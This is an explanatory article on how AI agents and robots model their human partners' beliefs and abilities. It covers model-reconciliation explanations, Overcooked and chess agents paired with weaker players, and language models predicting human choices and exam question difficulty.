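Chakraborti and colleagues compare such explanations with two that are easier to compute. One lists every difference between the models, including the door. The other lists only differences that concern actions in the plan. In this example the second list would be empty, because the two maps agree about the 8-minute route. The robot takes that route because of the state of the other two routes.

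### Searching for the shortest explanation

The robot finds the explanation by searching through corrected versions of the human's model. It starts from H and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. After each change it runs a planner to check whether π is now optimal. Since it tries small sets of corrections first, the first set that works is the smallest.

A rule of thumb speeds up the search by starting with corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best in the human's model. The commander expects the 5-minute route, so the search tries the first blockage. The 6-minute route then looks best, so the search tries the second blockage and never needs to consider the door.

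The number of possible versions doubles with each added difference, from eight for three differences to 1,024 for ten. In one block-stacking test problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, with ten. The shortest explanation contained one to three corrections in block-stacking and rover problems with ten differences. In delivery problems with five differences, it contained four or five, so the robot had to mention nearly every difference.

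A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. A person who knows none of this sees no point in the tuck, and telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough. If they later find out that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because they think lowering the torso is a separate step. The researchers define a longer kind of explanation, called minimally monotonic, that still holds whatever other differences the person discovers. Here, that means telling the person that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

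### Trying the explanations on people

The first tests involved no human participants. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, ran two experiments with maps of a building full of rubble. In the first, 22 students played the robot. They saw the correct map and a teammate's faulty one, and marked the corrections that would convince the teammate. The twelve who weren't told to be brief tended to mark every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently produce such explanations, but they don't do so by default when the maps are small and they have plenty of time.

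In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They won 50 points for a correct judgment and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly. But a participant who just trusted the robot would also have done well, since "optimal" was always the right answer after a complete explanation. On a few maps, a partial explanation showed only that the plan would work. Participants generally judged these correctly too, which is better evidence that they were using the content of the explanations.

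A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects, but this may be inefficient. In the study, the robot's optimal plans had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that were already optimal on the participant's map needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16. In the medical-kit example, the robot can't do what the person expects because it can't drive through the rubble.

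### When the robot doesn't know the person's map

The experimenters gave each participant a map, so they knew what the human's model contained. The original method likewise assumes that the robot has the human's model, in the same format as its own. A real commander may have heard about one blockage over the radio, or may remember a fire escape that the map doesn't show. The robot would show the curse of knowledge if it assumed that the commander knew about the second blockage because the robot did. It would then mention only the first, and the commander would ask about the 6-minute route.

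One remedy is to give the robot several possible versions of the human's model, with a probability for each. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) does this, on the grounds that a single fixed approximation is more likely to be inaccurate.

Suppose the robot is sure that the commander hasn't heard about the first blockage, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they know about the second and an independent 10 percent chance that they believe a collapsed 7-minute fire escape is still usable. Naming only the first blockage then has a 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent, chance of being enough. Naming both raises this to 90 percent. Mentioning the fire escape as well covers every case the robot has considered, though the extra sentence is probably unnecessary. Even this fuller explanation doesn't cover a route that only the commander has thought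 of.

The robot can also learn about the person's model from their questions. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, represent a less expert person's model as the robot's model with some kinds of fact left out. In their example, a Mars rover returns to base before collecting a rock sample, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the sample. The operator may be unaware of any of four details: whether the battery is above 25, 50 or 75 percent, and whether the rover's storage is full. Depending on which details the operator knows, there are up to 16 possible versions of the operator's model.

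The operator's question suggests that they think the direct trip would work, so the rover discards every model in which it would fail. It then looks for an explanation that works for the least detailed of the remaining models, because the same explanation will also work for anyone who knows more. Here it is enough to explain that sampling rock requires a battery level above 75 percent. The rover also explains how to tell when the battery is above that level, so it can close a simple conceptual gap as well as a knowledge gap.

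This method applies only to people whose understanding is coarse but correct, which is also a limitation of the tutor's overlay model. Sreedharan and colleagues say they could extend the method to mistaken beliefs.

In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues predict which explanations will help people understand a robot, without an explicit model of what those people believe. They show people messages about the robot and then individual steps of its behaviour, and ask whether each step makes sense. A program learns from the answers which messages are likely to make which steps understandable. In their warehouse example, a new employee can't see why a robot keeps visiting its docking station. Telling the employee that the station recharges the battery doesn't help if they think the battery is full. The program could learn from people's answers that this message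 often fails, without representing anyone's beliefs about batteries. But the answers have to come from people who understand the task in much the same way as the new employee.

### When the facts are not enough

The second assumption of the 2017 paper is that the human can plan as well as the robot, so someone who has the relevant facts will also reach the right conclusion. This is realistic when there are only three routes. But in a building with forty junctions, a commander who hears that two corridors are blocked may still fail to work out the best remaining route. Model reconciliation in its original form can't represent this capability gap, and neither could the theory behind the earnings experiments.

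In the human-subject study, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was already optimal on their own map. The robot had no relevant difference to point out, so the explanation was empty. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed these requests partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a plan, since people are not optimal planners. The result comes from only 40 cases and can't separate the two causes.

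Besides correcting the map, some participants in the first experiment added notes comparing the plan's cost with the cost of alternatives, which left the other person with less to calculate. The 2017 paper suggests comparing the robot's plan with a few good plans that a person might think of, or accepting a plan that is nearly optimal in the person's model.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) uses the user's questions to add constraints to the planning problem. In its account, the user and the system may still have different models, but the explanation doesn't consist of corrections to the user's. If the commander asks why the robot isn't taking the 5-minute route, the planner can look for a plan that uses that route and report that there isn't one. The planner does the reasoning, so this suits a commander with a capability gap. However, the commander has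 to think of the right alternatives to ask about, and hearing that no plan exists doesn't tell them about the rubble.

The number of corrections in an explanation is also a rough measure of how easy it is to follow. Several explanations may tie for shortest, and users value some of these more than others even when they are equivalent in theory, according to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020). A robot that models how its partner reasons, as well as what the partner believes, could choose between them.

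A third assumption is that the robot's model is correct. If a crew has just cleared the 6-minute route and only the commander knows, the robot will try to correct the commander's belief even though it is true. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the human correct the robot in response to an explanation.

### What the person thinks the agent knows

Now suppose the commander knows about both blockages but thinks the robot still has the old map. A robot that tracks only what the commander believes about the building finds nothing to explain, and the commander spends time warning it about rubble it has already seen. To notice the misunderstanding, the robot needs a second-order model, an estimate of what the commander thinks the robot knows.

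In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built such a model for a program that learns from a human teacher. The teacher has a secret rule for sorting cards into two bins by colour, fill, number or shape. For example, red cards might go in the first bin and blue in the second, while green can go in either. The teacher places one card at a time, the learner comments on what it has worked out so far, and the teacher ends the session once they think the learner knows the rule.

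The learner's model allows for two biases in teachers. A teacher may keep placing cards that illustrate the rule, such as more red and blue ones, and neglect cards that would rule out other explanations, such as shape. A teacher may also expect the learner's comments to be about the rule the teacher has in mind. The learner considers several possible teachers, with and without these biases, and gives more weight to those whose predicted choices match the cards it sees. It also tracks what each possible teacher would think the learner knows.

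When this differs enough from what the learner actually knows, the learner says so. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to be teaching a rule about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. The teacher can then choose a card that distinguishes a shape rule from a fill rule.

Callaghan and colleagues analysed results from 30 people who each taught three versions of the learner. Two versions had no second-order model. For a fair comparison, these could also make two comments at once, one at the moments when the second-order model would have and the other at random times. After two comments from the second-order learner, people chose cards that were more informative, relative to the best card available at that point, than they did with either alternative. They also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others).

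The study gives weaker evidence that teachers ended up with a more accurate idea of what the learner knew. The most direct measure is how many cards they kept placing after the learner had worked out the rule. Neither this number nor the teachers' confidence differed significantly between the three versions, and many teachers said they couldn't tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task may have been too simple to show larger effects. A more complex task would require more computation, because the learner has to update a model of a person who is in turn modelling the learner.

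Language models can also answer questions about what a partner believes about them, but a correct answer may have a simpler source than a model of the partner's beliefs. *Mind or Message?* (2026) studied simulated conversations between language-model agents with hidden priorities. When asked what its partner believed about its priorities, an agent matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 percent of the time, although that belief was right only 51.2 percent of the time. The paper's explanation is that both agents drew on the same conversation and neither kept a separate model of what the other privately wanted. It is also hard to rule out that the agents projected their own priorities into their answers, which matched their true top priority 68.8 percent of the time, not significantly less than 72.5 percent.

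### Following two people's beliefs in conversation

An assistant that supports a team has to track what each member believes about the task. Team researchers say that people have a shared mental model when their understandings of the task and of each other's roles overlap or are compatible. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tested whether language models can track those understandings from what people say. They used six recorded conversations (1,142 utterances) between a searcher inside a building and a director elsewhere who had an incomplete map.

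Three language models read the transcripts and recorded each person's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance. Two human annotators did the same from the transcripts. The annotators then produced a reference version with the help of video from the searcher's head camera. Finally, a language model compared each transcript-based record with the reference and sorted the discrepancies into four types:

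- A belief contradiction means that the searcher and the director hold opposing beliefs about the same thing.
- An omission means that the record lacks a belief or goal found in the reference.
- An unsupported belief is one that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts.
- A false belief is one that is wrong according to the reference.

The table adds up the reported counts for all six conversations.

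| Who wrote the record | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Gemma | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |
| Human annotators | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |

The language models attributed more unsupported beliefs to people than the human annotators did. An assistant that does this might assume the director has understood an instruction when nothing in the conversation shows it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found that the models had particular trouble with spatial reasoning and with the hesitations and false starts of ordinary speech.

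The totals are a poor way to rank the language models, however, because each model judged its own record. A low count may mean that the record was good or that the model missed problems in it. The second seems more likely for Gemma, which reported only one omission in six conversations. The researchers checked the judgments by hand for one conversation and found that 88 percent of the discrepancies reported by o3-mini were genuine, compared with 79 percent for Gemma and 73 percent for Claude. When Claude judged the human annotators' record, only 52 percent of the discrepancies it reported were genuine. A contradiction is also not necessarily an error, because a good record should show when the searcher and the director really do disagree about where a box is.

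Some of the omissions were unavoidable because the video showed things that nobody mentioned, and anyone reading only the transcript would miss them, however well they reasoned. Stronger models were also available by 2026, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz expect that maps or images would reduce the number of unsupported beliefs.

*Are you with me?*, a companion study by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, looked for the same four types of discrepancy in 20 two-person teams. One player held written descriptions of the objects to find, and the other had the binoculars needed to see them. A language model detected 1,447 discrepancies over four rounds, mostly omissions, where one player's picture of the task lacked something the other believed. A team's average count over the first three rounds predicted its count in the fourth, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers caution that this may only show that some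 teams consistently have more discrepancies than others. An assistant could still use these counts to decide which teams need more frequent checks.

### Keeping a record that can be corrected

Model reconciliation needs a precise model of the human, which somebody has to build. Language models can interpret ordinary conversation, but they may attribute beliefs to people on little evidence and fail to revise them. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a language model with a separate, structured partner model. The language model would suggest what a person believes, wants or has committed to, and the partner model would store each suggestion with its evidence, uncertainty and history.

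In the medical-kit example, one entry might read "the commander believes the 6-minute route is open", with a probability of 80 percent and a note that the commander's map shows it as clear. If the commander then says "I heard the east corridor is gone", the language model would identify the corridor and lower the probability. The planner could use the updated entry to shorten its explanation. If the language model misunderstood which corridor the commander meant, someone could trace the error to that remark and correct it.

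Mirsky and colleagues say such a record should show whose belief each entry describes, what supports it and whether it is still current. This would help with the commander who thinks the robot has the old map, since the robot could store "the second route is blocked", "the commander knows this" and "the commander thinks the robot doesn't" as separate entries. It could also help with unsupported beliefs, because an entry without evidence would stand out. But a language model can cite a remark that doesn't support its conclusion, so the suggestions would still need checking.

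The proposal does not include an experiment. Mirsky and colleagues want researchers to test whether these partner models help systems anticipate what people will do, ask for clarification and recover from misunderstandings, over time and with different partners. Such tests would also have to cover what a person can work out from what they know. For example, an entry in the model that records that the commander knows about both blockages doesn't show whether they have realised that the 8-minute route is now the best one.

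## Game-playing agents paired with weaker partners

Cooperative games are a good way to study differences in ability because both players see the whole kitchen or chessboard. A poor move therefore comes from weaker ability or different habits, rather than missing information about the position.

Treating a weaker player as an equal does little harm in competition but can lead to poor results in cooperation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent assumes its opponent will reply perfectly and chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, but the human replies badly and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent chooses a move that earns each of them 8 points if its partner replies well, but the human replies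 badly and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

Suppose the agent in the cooperative game also had a safe move, worth 7 points whatever the partner did. The risky move is worth 1 + 7p on average, where p is the chance that the partner replies well. If the agent would reply well 99 percent of the time and assumes the same of its partner, it values the risky move at 7.93 and takes it. If the partner actually replies well 70 percent of the time, the risky move is worth 5.9, less than the safe one.

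An agent can learn this assumption from its training, without anyone programming it in. In self-play, a common way of training game-playing programs, an agent plays against or alongside copies of itself. Its partner always has the same skill and habits as it does, so it gets no practice working with anyone else.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested the effect in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens with different difficulties. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

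The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games per kitchen of people playing together and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained a neural network on each set to copy what people did, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network became the training partner for a new agent, which learned by trial and error to score as highly as possible. The other stood in for a human player in the tests. For comparison, the researchers trained one agent by self-play and another in a small population of agents that learned by playing with each other.

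The comparison agents scored very well with partners like themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match a network that only copied human play. The agent trained with a model of people did much better.

Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. With those games restored, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant.

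The effect may have been smaller with people than in simulation because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same path, even when someone was standing in it. People made up for the agent's poor model of them by learning to keep out of the way, which the simulated stand-in could not do.

Other failures show that "weaker" doesn't fully describe the human partners. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and would wait there for the person to deliver the soup while the person was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually relied on everyone moving in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Using the bottom pot or walking the other way is a valid way to play, and causes trouble only because the agent has learned a different convention.

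Training with a human model may have helped for another reason. The model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may simply have exposed its partner to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because training in a population should also have provided variety but didn't help. However, they accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

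An inaccurate human model can also hurt performance. In two of the kitchens, a planning program calculated its best actions from a model of its partner. It did well with the exact model of the stand-in. But when it used the other human model, which came from the same kind of recordings, the program and the stand-in often got stuck repeating the same actions for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

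Later work has tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners, but variety in the partners' technique may not be enough. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of the game that includes tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied pool of partners ignored a person who was collecting only tomatoes, and they ended up with a worthless soup of tomatoes and onions. The paper proposes including partners with different preferences in the pool, even preferences that lower the score.

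*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) focuses on habits such as which way to walk round the kitchen. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with its agent than with an expert human partner, which was not true of the other three agents tested. *CooT* (2025) takes a third approach, in which the agent adapts to its partner based on the play it has seen so far.

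### Predicting the moves of a chess player

The Overcooked researchers had only a few dozen recordings to learn from. Chess players on the website Lichess had played over a billion games by 2020, and each player has a rating based on their results. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) used these games to build Maia, a program that predicts the move a human player of a given rating will make.

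Many websites weaken a strong chess program to give people a beatable opponent, usually by limiting how many moves ahead it can search. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether these weakened programs also play like weaker people. They collected 10,000 games for each of nine rating levels from 1100 to 1900, left out the openings and any moves made in a rush, and counted how often each program chose the move the human had played.

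Weakened chess programs were poor models of weak players. Fifteen versions of Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. All of them matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was generally the best predictor even of fairly weak players. Leela, which learned chess by self-play, matched up to 46 percent, but no version matched players at one rating level much better than players at another.

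Maia uses a neural network similar to Leela's. The main differences are that it learns from human games instead of self-play and chooses a move without searching ahead. Adding search made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, perhaps because search finds moves that people overlook. The researchers trained nine versions, one for each rating level, on 12 million games each. The table shows which players each program predicted best.

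| Program | Rating of players predicted best | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 1 move deep | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

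(A "move" of search depth here is a move by one player.)

Most of Maia's advantage comes from learning how people play in general. Even in the worst mismatch, the 1900 version correctly predicted 46 percent of moves by 1100-rated players, which equals the best conventional program's result for any group. Matching the version to the player's rating adds a few percentage points. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes, though both predicted good moves more accurately. But Maia still fails to predict nearly half of all moves, and it doesn't describe what a player has or hasn't understood about the position.

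Its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), replaces the separate versions with a single model. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treats Maia as the state of the art and claims to improve on it by 25 percent. The paper notes that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move, and proposes a method that tries to capture it.

### Chess programs for a weaker teammate

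A stronger agent benefits from predicting a weaker partner's moves only if it can plan around them. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this in two forms of team chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). In the tag-team version, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak teammate plays it, and the teammates can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong teammate names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses the move.

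The weak player on both teams was the 1100 version of Maia, which plays like someone at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. One team paired it with Leela, the other with one of three new programs:

- Tree searches ahead using Maia's own predictions and evaluations, so it concentrates on the sort of positions that Maia's moves lead to.
- Expector works out who might play the next two moves after its own. In tag-team chess there are four equally likely combinations, and it chooses the move with the best average chance of winning across them. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
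- Attuned is a copy of Leela that the researchers trained further on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia shared the moves.

The table gives each program's win share against Leela, with a draw counted as half a win. The first two columns are for team games, and the last is for ordinary chess without partners. The table also shows the results when another copy of Maia took the strong player's place.

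| Program | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector (tag-team version in ordinary chess) | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned (tag-team version in ordinary chess) | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three programs beat Leela in both team games despite being far weaker on their own. Maia's results rule out the possibility that any weaker, more similar partner would have worked. In the tag-team games, Expector's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But Expector's weak teammate lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. Expector played slightly worse moves to reach positions that its team could handle better.

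Part of Expector's gain came from setting traps for the other team's weak player, so the word "compatible" is slightly generous. A version that only set traps won 62.5 percent, and one that only tried to help its teammate won 57 percent. Both versions use a partner model, but only helping the teammate is what one would want from an assistant.

Hamade and colleagues also paired the programs with weak players of a different strength than they were built for. The next table shows the win shares when a program built for the 1100 version of Maia played with the 1900 version, and the reverse.

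| Program and game | Built for 1100, paired with 1900 | Built for 1900, paired with 1100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, tag team | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Expector, tag team | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Attuned, tag team | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Tree, hand and brain | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Expector, hand and brain | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Attuned, hand and brain | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Programs did worse when they underestimated the weaker players than when they overestimated them. Hamade and colleagues suspect that programs built for the 1100 version make worse moves to set traps, which backfires when a better player doesn't fall for them. An assistant has no opponent to trap, so this difference may not appear in ordinary cooperation.

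A rough model of an individual can still be useful. The researchers tested Expector with 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate one player, but gave it only the general version with the nearest rating as a model. Its median win share was 53.3 percent, well below the 66.5 percent with an exact model, but it won significantly more than half of the points with 18 of the 23.

Matching the partner's strength isn't enough, though. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, Expector and Attuned, both built for Maia, each won only 44 percent of their games. Two equally weak players may make different mistakes. All the weak players in these experiments were programs, so how well the approach works with people is still unknown.

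### Mistake or missing fact?

A partner's ability also affects what an observer should infer about their knowledge. A simple way to represent ability is the noisy-choice model, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. People choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always:

P(action) ∝ exp(b × value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each action is exp(b × value) for that action, divided by the sum of exp(b × value) over all available actions. The number b represents the person's ability. When b is 0, they choose at random, and as b grows, they choose the best action more reliably. If there are two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, someone with b = 1 picks the better one 73 percent of the time, and someone with b = 5 picks it 99.3 percent of the time.

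Now suppose a robot sees its partner take a blocked route, worth 0, instead of a clear one, worth 1. Before this, the robot thought there was a 50 percent chance that the partner knew about the block. The blocked route looks shorter on the map, so someone unaware of the block would take it with a probability of 0.8. Someone who knew would take it only by mistake, with a probability of 1 / (1 + eᵇ). Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the partner knew:

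P(knew) = 0.5 × mistake / (0.5 × mistake + 0.5 × 0.8)

| Assumed ability, b | Chance of taking the blocked route despite knowing | Probability that the partner knew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 12% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

From the same action, a robot that assumes b = 5 infers that the partner almost certainly didn't know, while a robot that assumes b = 1 infers a one in four chance that the partner knew and chose badly anyway.

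This is the tutoring program's calculation after a wrong answer, with the chance of a mistake as the slip rate, except that the slip rate now depends on how able the observer thinks the person is. An observer who overestimates ability will put mistakes down to ignorance, so the robot will tell its partner about the block again when the partner actually needs help comparing routes. An observer who underestimates ability will mistake a partner who hasn't heard about the block for someone who is bad at finding their way.

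Ability matters much less when the partner does well. If the partner takes the clear route, the probability that they knew about the block rises to 83 percent with b = 5 and 79 percent with b = 1.

A robot can separate the two explanations by watching choices in which its partner clearly has all the facts. Suppose the partner can see two open corridors whose values differ by 1, and takes the better one in seven out of ten such choices. This suggests a b of about 0.85. For the blocked route, that value gives a 27 percent probability that the partner knew. A robot that hasn't seen any such choices shouldn't settle on one value of b. If it considers values of 1 and 5 equally likely, the probability that the partner knew is 15 percent.

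The model's weakness is that it treats mistakes as random, except that worse ones are rarer. The chess results suggest that people's mistakes follow patterns that a single measure of strength doesn't capture. For example, if most newcomers to a building overlook the same side corridor, a lower b makes every wrong turn more likely but doesn't predict that they will miss that corridor in particular.

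### Do language models expect people to be rational?

Language models have no explicit b, but researchers can compare the models' predictions with what people do. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) did this with a large set of human decisions. They asked models including GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-8B both to simulate people's choices and to predict them.

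Liu and colleagues report that in both cases the models' answers were closer to expected value theory than people's choices were. Someone following this theory multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. For example, a 50 percent chance of $100 is worth $50, so they would choose it over a certain $45. Many people would take the $45, and a model that predicts they would gamble is overestimating how closely people follow the theory. The noisy-choice model could only partly describe these people, since someone who always prefers the safe option isn't choosing at random.

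People also overestimate how rationally others act. Liu and colleagues compared what models and people infer from someone else's decisions, and found that the two were highly correlated. They conclude that the models match people's expectation that others will act rationally, rather than how people actually behave. This makes the error harder to catch, because a human reviewer who shares the model's assumption may find its explanation of someone's choice convincing.

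Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In the Digital Trends news item *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, Priyadarshini describes another study with a similar finding for strategic situations, though this evidence is second-hand.

Two studies from 2026 examine a related matter, the choices models make themselves. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade made every model more likely to choose the expensive product, as it does with people. Under the theory of human choice they used, such descriptions make people care less about price and more about quality. Both changes appeared in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and description that they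 could analyse, so the models' choices apparently shifted for different reasons than people's do.

Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, tested language models on a wide range of experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but large, advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

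The two studies' results imply that a model that uses its own answers to predict people's would overestimate people most in tasks about beliefs, where its own answers are often rational. Neither study measures how well the models predict people.

### Asking what one would do oneself

Projection can be a deliberate method of prediction as well as a bias. It requires no data about the partner and no separate model of how they think.

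Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, found signs that some language models do this. They put two agents, a robot and a simulated human, in a virtual home and gave them 1,000 household tasks, such as carrying plates to the kitchen. Separate copies of the same language model controlled the two agents, and the copies couldn't message each other. In some runs, each agent had to predict the other's next action before choosing its own.

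The researchers varied what the agents learned about each other when they were in the same room. In one condition, the agents automatically shared what they knew about where objects were. In another, each could see what the other was doing. The table shows how often the robot correctly predicted the type of action, such as picking something up.

| Language model | Neither | Shared object locations | Visible partner |
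|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.0% | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 43.6% | 52.9% |

For Gemini, sharing object locations helped about as much as seeing the partner, although the locations contain no information about the partner's plans. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that projection could explain this. Once both agents know where everything is, an agent can predict its partner's next move from what it would do itself. The Llama models seem to have relied more on observing the partner's actions. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

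Even when both agents used the same language model, having to predict the partner's actions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 cases, across four language models and four information conditions, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. One likely reason is that an agent sometimes left a job undone because it had predicted that its partner would do it. The accuracy figures are also inflated, because they count a prediction as correct if it names what the partner is already doing. When only the next action counted, accuracy for the type of action fell by more than a third on average.

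Projection works best when partners have similar information, abilities, goals and habits. A self-play agent cooperates well with its own copy because the two share all of these. Projection can also work between unequal partners when a situation has one obvious good choice. All the chess programs predicted human moves better when the best move was much better than the second best. Many of those moves were simple, such as recapturing a piece.

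Predicting a partner's choice by asking "what would I do?" fails when the partners differ in a way that affects the choice. The other cook may prefer tomatoes, or a weaker chess partner may miss a tactic that a strong program finds at once. Sharing information fixes only one of these differences. In the household tasks, the simulated human could clean things and switch on appliances but the robot could not, so predictions based on what the robot would do left out some of the human's options.

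An agent can check whether projection is working by comparing its predictions with what its partner does. Carroll and colleagues made this comparison after their user study and found that the self-play agents' own choices predicted people's actions poorly, while networks trained on human games predicted them fairly well. An agent that made the same comparison during play could have learned after a few soups that its partner was using both pots.

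## Language models judging which exam questions students find hard

A language model may pass a medical licensing exam and still fail to predict which of the exam's questions medical students get wrong. Exam boards would like to predict how hard a question is because they now have to try each new one on hundreds of people, which is slow and expensive and risks leaking the question. The task is also a good test of how well an AI system models what people know, since its predictions can be checked against students' recorded results.

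Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, set this task for 21 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. They used four sets of questions whose difficulty was known from student testing:

- 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each of which more than 300 medical students had answered
- 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams
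- 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, an American college admission test
- 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT

The medical and Cambridge questions have numerical difficulty scores, while the SAT questions are only labelled "easy", "medium" or "hard". Each model received a question with its correct answer and estimated how difficult the question was, so it couldn't misjudge the difficulty simply because it had failed to solve the question.

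### Comparing two rankings

Li and colleagues measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which a model and the students rank the questions. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. Suppose students' results put five questions in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a model ranks the same questions 2, 4, 1, 5, 3. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The model has put six of the ten possible pairs of questions in the right order. Guessing would get five right on average.

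The 21 models did about as well as this, with a mean correlation of 0.28. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | USMLE | Cambridge | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
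| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Mean of all 21 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The full results are more mixed than the headline of The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* suggests. The headline is based on comparisons like that between GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1. But the Llama 2 models were among the worst both at answering the questions and at ranking them by difficulty, and GPT-5 had the best result of all on the medical questions.

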